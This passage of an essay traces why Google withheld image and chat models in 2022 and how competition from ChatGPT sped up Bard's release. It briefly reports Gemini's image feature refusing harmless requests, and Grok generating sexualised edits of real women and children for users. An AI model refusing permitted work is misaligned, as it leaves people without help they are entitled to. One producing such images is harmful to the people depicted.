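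The training data turned out to be worse than Google had said. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web links that Stability AI had drawn its training data from, included links to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the datasets, took them offline. The study did not establish how many such images were in LAION-400M, but LAION had built both collections from the same archive of the web. Researchers could find the images only because LAION had published its links, and nobody outside Google could search Google's internal datasets in the same way.

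The fear of harassment also proved justified. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to edit photographs of real women and girls so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

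These cases support most of Google's 2022 fears, but they are much weaker evidence for its warning about misinformation, because the people who abused Grok mostly wanted to humiliate someone rather than deceive the public.

### Whether withholding the models prevented any harm

By withholding Imagen and Parti, Google prevented people outside the company from misusing them. Whether this prevented any harm depends on what those people could use instead. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called for more attention to marginal risk, which is the harm people can do with a model beyond what they can already do with other tools.

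By that standard, Google's case was strongest in the summer of 2022. No comparable model was available to download, so releasing Imagen's weights in May would have given abusers a powerful tool that nobody could take back. After August, abusers had Stable Diffusion. It was worse than Imagen at following complicated descriptions, but that matters little for making fake nudes.

Others soon reproduced Imagen's design too. In 2022 the programmer Phil Wang began publishing code for an open version, working from the paper. The code could not generate images without a trained model, and training one of this size was expensive. In April 2023 DeepFloyd, a research group backed by Stability AI, released a trained model called IF that closely followed Imagen's design. IF processed descriptions with the same language model as Imagen, one that Google had made public years earlier. DeepFloyd reported an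 FID of 6.66, better than Imagen's 7.27. Withholding Imagen therefore delayed an open model of its kind by about eleven months at most.

The case for withholding a demo was weaker from the start. Google could have blocked requests for people and shut the demo down if the filters failed, and DALL-E 2 was already in use. xAI fully controlled Grok and still did great harm with it, by letting users undress real people in photographs. But a demo of the Imagen model that Google announced in May 2022 would not have let users edit photographs, because the model worked only from text.

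Google's decision to withhold its models also could not have stopped Stability AI from training on LAION data or xAI from launching a feature with poor safeguards. At most, it probably left people who wanted to abuse a powerful image generator with fewer to choose from for a few months, and no one has measured how much harm that prevented.

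## How Google came to release its models after ChatGPT

Google began letting outsiders try LaMDA, under tight limits, three months before ChatGPT appeared. On 25 August 2022 it began rolling out AI Test Kitchen, an app it had announced in May. People in the United States could ask for access, and Google admitted them in small groups, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). In October, Google invited people in New Zealand to register too (Google, 2022).

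The app offered three demos. In one, users named a place and LaMDA helped them imagine it. In another, LaMDA broke a goal into lists of smaller tasks. The third was an open-ended chat about dogs. 9to5Google reported that Google had improved the model's safety and added several layers of protection, including techniques to keep conversations on topic. These limits reduced the chance of an offensive reply, but they also kept Google from learning much about how the public would use a chatbot that could discuss anything.

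On 2 November, Google previewed two more demos, this time using Imagen (9to5Google, *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories*, 2022). City Dreamer would draw cities and Wobble would draw monsters. Gizmodo called these uses "extremely limited". Neither demo was meant to draw people, and pictures of people had caused most of Google's worries about Imagen in May.

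### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it passed a million users in early December. At a staff meeting that month, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since LaMDA had existed for a while. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar technology but that its mistakes would do more damage, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google (Newsio, 2022).

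Dean told the staff that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving "more conservatively". He said factual errors mattered most in anything like search, while bias, toxicity and safety mattered in other uses. A model with low confidence in an answer, he said, might still output a false claim, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. But he said Google very much wanted to put its language models into products where people would notice them, and Pichai promised "a lot" for 2023.

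In public, Google still urged caution. James Manyika, its senior vice president for technology and society, told a conference that such technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

Pichai had declared a "code red" inside the company. A January 2023 New York Times report, carried by Deccan Herald, said he had also called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019. They reviewed the company's AI strategy and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. A panel of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to discuss Google's AI plans. Google now intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023.

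Google also changed how it reviewed its AI products. Khaleej Times, which ran the same report, described a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", in which Google pushed the employees who checked AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. Teams developing AI would conduct some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. The internal slides behind this account listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks of the technology. For a chatbot in search, Google's priorities were to get facts right, ensure safety and remove misinformation. For other products it set a lower standard. It would try to limit toxic or dangerous output, for example by blocking certain words, but did not expect to prevent it entirely.

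*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, gives the most specific evidence of a lower standard. It drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scores its products' readiness in areas such as child safety and fairness, its term for reducing bias. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. She said products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, rather than 99%. Outsiders can't tell how much extra bias this allowed without knowing how Google calculated the scores. It was still a striking change, because Google's leaders had reportedly refused to release Meena partly over its shortcomings on fairness.

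### Bard and the reviewers who advised against it

On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). Selected testers would get it first, and the public would get it in the following weeks. He promised that Google would use their feedback and its own testing to make sure Bard met "a high bar for quality, safety, and groundedness" (BNN Bloomberg, *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI 'Bard' to early testers*, 2023).

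Two days later, Reuters pointed out an error in Google's advertisement, in which Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The mistake was unlikely to hurt anyone, but it was the kind of embarrassment Dean had described.

Employees who tried Bard before its release found more dangerous mistakes. According to Insurance Journal, one said Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another thought its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

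Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* gives the New York Times account of the formal review. In March, two members of Gennai's team wrote a risk evaluation of Bard and recommended that Google block the launch because they believed the chatbot was not ready, even with its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

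Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg separately that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had approved a limited experimental launch with better guardrails and disclaimers.

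Neither news organisation published the two versions of the document, so readers cannot judge whether Gennai weakened or strengthened the warnings. But in her reply, she explained why a recommendation would not have belonged in it, and her reason is troubling. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. If that label also stopped reviewers from advising against a launch, it weakened the review when Google most needed one.

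Gennai's team was also under pressure from senior management. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she told the team about a meeting between Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, and the review council's executives. Walker asked for their concerns and then said, "Let's get in line." According to Gennai, he told the executives to speed up AI projects, and some answered that they would maintain safety standards.

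Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Some employees thought Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google had also given staff a list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard, which its two responsible-AI teams had drawn up, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 Washington Post report.

### MusicLM and Imagen become products

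Google's researchers were still withholding models while its executives hurried to release Bard. In January 2023 they published a paper on MusicLM, which generates music from a written description, and said they had no plans to release it. They worried that it would copy other people's work. In one test, about 1% of its output roughly matched music in its training data. On 10 May, Google let people sign up to try MusicLM in AI Test Kitchen. The app blocked requests to imitate named artists or produce vocals.

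Those blocks made it harder to copy a particular singer, but they would not necessarily have stopped the model from reproducing a melody it had memorised. Google probably released the model because it had become more willing to release experimental AI in general, rather than in response to a competitor in music. No rival music generator had anything like ChatGPT's audience.

Imagen took longer to become a widely available product. Google began offering it to selected business customers in May 2023. In August it added SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's software can detect even after some editing. The Parti researchers had proposed watermarks a year earlier. In October Google let people in the United States who had signed up for its search experiments generate pictures in Search. In February 2024 it added Imagen 2 to Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later.

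Google also described preparing its training data more carefully. Before training Imagen 3, which it released in 2024, it removed unsafe, violent, low-quality and AI-generated pictures. It filtered both users' requests and the finished pictures. These measures addressed several of the problems Google had cited in 2022.

The bias was harder to correct. The original Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin, so Google tuned Gemini's image feature to show a range of people. In February 2024 users asked it for German soldiers from 1943, and it drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew America's founders as people of several races. Google stopped the feature from generating people on 22 February, three weeks after its launch. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had failed to account for requests where showing a range of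 people was clearly wrong. The model had also become far too cautious and refused harmless requests.

Google brought back pictures of people in late August, starting with paying customers, but still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or any pictures of children. The episode gives some support both to Google's earlier caution and to the critics who had wanted outsiders to test such models in 2022. Google had been right to expect that flaws in how its models drew people would embarrass it, but users found this flaw within weeks.

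### How far competition explains the change

The timing is strong evidence that competition mattered. Google's executives had turned down requests for a public chatbot demo for years, then opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Between the two releases, they sped up reviews and reportedly accepted lower fairness scores. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who had wanted to release Meena, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" from OpenAI's pushing Google. Another former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers sometimes had trouble getting access to the company's own best models and often tried ideas on other companies' models first.

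The US Justice Department made the same argument in its antitrust case over Google's dominance of search. Fortune (2023) reported the department's claim that Google stopped hesitating and declared a code red as soon as Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft's plans to put ChatGPT into Bing, became public. The department wanted to show that Google moved faster when it had a serious rival, but its timing is a little off. Bloomberg reported that Google's leaders had declared the code red by December, before Microsoft showed its new version of Bing in February, so ChatGPT's popularity was enough to alarm them.

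AI Test Kitchen is the best evidence that Google would have released its models without ChatGPT. Google announced it six months before ChatGPT came out, so it was already moving towards some kind of release. But a demo for chatting about dogs was much more limited than Bard, and Google had given no date for a general chatbot. The Imagen trial is weaker evidence because the public was already using DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion by November 2022, so Google may have been responding to competition there too.

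Pichai has said that Google would have released a chatbot anyway. In October 2025 he told an audience at Dreamforce, a technology conference, that "in a different world" it would probably have done so "maybe a few months down the line". NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as adding that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that releasing it would have carried a lot of risk. In April 2026, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he guessed that in that world Google would have shipped its version "nine months later or something like that". Nine months after ChatGPT's release was the end of August 2023, about five months after Google opened Bard.

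Even on Pichai's account, competition brought the release forward. Google has not published evidence that LaMDA passed a safety threshold between August 2022 and March 2023, which would be needed to show that the company was simply waiting for a safe enough chatbot. Most of the changes that reporters documented in those months were to the threshold itself. Competition explains the speed of the release and the lower standard well, but Google might eventually have released its chatbot without it.

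### Safety or reputation

On the podcast, Pichai gave a safety reason for not having released LaMDA earlier. He said the version he saw inside Google was "a lot more toxic" and the company "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google had deliberately constrained the version in AI Test Kitchen, and it did not yet have a complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of replies people rate highly. Google's own safety tests of LaMDA, published in January 2022, partly support him, since the model still fell well short of human writers.

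Pichai also said that Google's long attention to search quality had perhaps given it a higher standard than others for an acceptable product. At Dreamforce, he said the chatbot had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". Both remarks are closer to Dean's argument about reputation. Pichai said he had been excited when ChatGPT launched because he "knew the window had shifted".

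If he was right, that helps explain how Google could release a chatbot with known faults. Millions of people had already used a chatbot that made things up, and many of them liked it anyway. A false answer from Bard could do as much harm to someone who believed it as it could have a year earlier, but it was less likely to shock the public. Google also had more to lose than before by not having a chatbot.

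Speaking at Stanford University in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) said that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it, which good for them". He also said that after publishing its Transformer paper, Google had underinvested in computing power and not taken the technology as seriously as it should have, which suggests that some of its apparent restraint was neglect.

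Pichai, Brin and Dean are not neutral witnesses. Pichai was defending his own record, and his two estimates of the delay differ. Brin, who had returned to work on Google's AI, was discussing mistakes after the company had largely caught up. Dean was trying to reassure worried employees, but his remarks deserve more weight than the other two men's later recollections because he made them within days of ChatGPT's release. He cited both safety problems and the risk to Google's reputation. The safety problems were real, but Google released Bard without having solved them, so reputation and commercial advantage explain the timing better.

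### Restraint after Bard

As Google released more models, it published less about how they worked. In February 2023 Dean told his researchers that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Some researchers left over limits on publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's combined AI laboratory, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Outsiders could now use Google's best models, which they couldn't do with Imagen in 2022, but Google gave less detail about how it made them than it had about Imagen, mainly to protect its commercial lead.

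Google rewrote its AI Principles in February 2025 and removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It still promises testing, human oversight and efforts to avoid unfair bias. It also commits to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, though it judges both itself. Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave global competition for leadership in AI as one reason for the revision.

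In April 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI developer, also withheld a model on safety grounds, restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview rather than releasing it to the public because of a leap in its ability to hack software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

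Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos was one dangerous skill that evaluators could test, whereas Google had cited bias, offensive content and possible misuse, often without figures. Anthropic also gave Mythos to selected organisations to help them secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Google had offered no such programme for Meena, Imagen or Parti.

The restriction was also short. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Google appears never to have released Meena, and it took about a year to offer Imagen even to selected businesses. A brief delay could also be more useful for Anthropic than it was for OpenAI with GPT-2, because software companies that get the tools before attackers do can find and repair flaws in their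 code.
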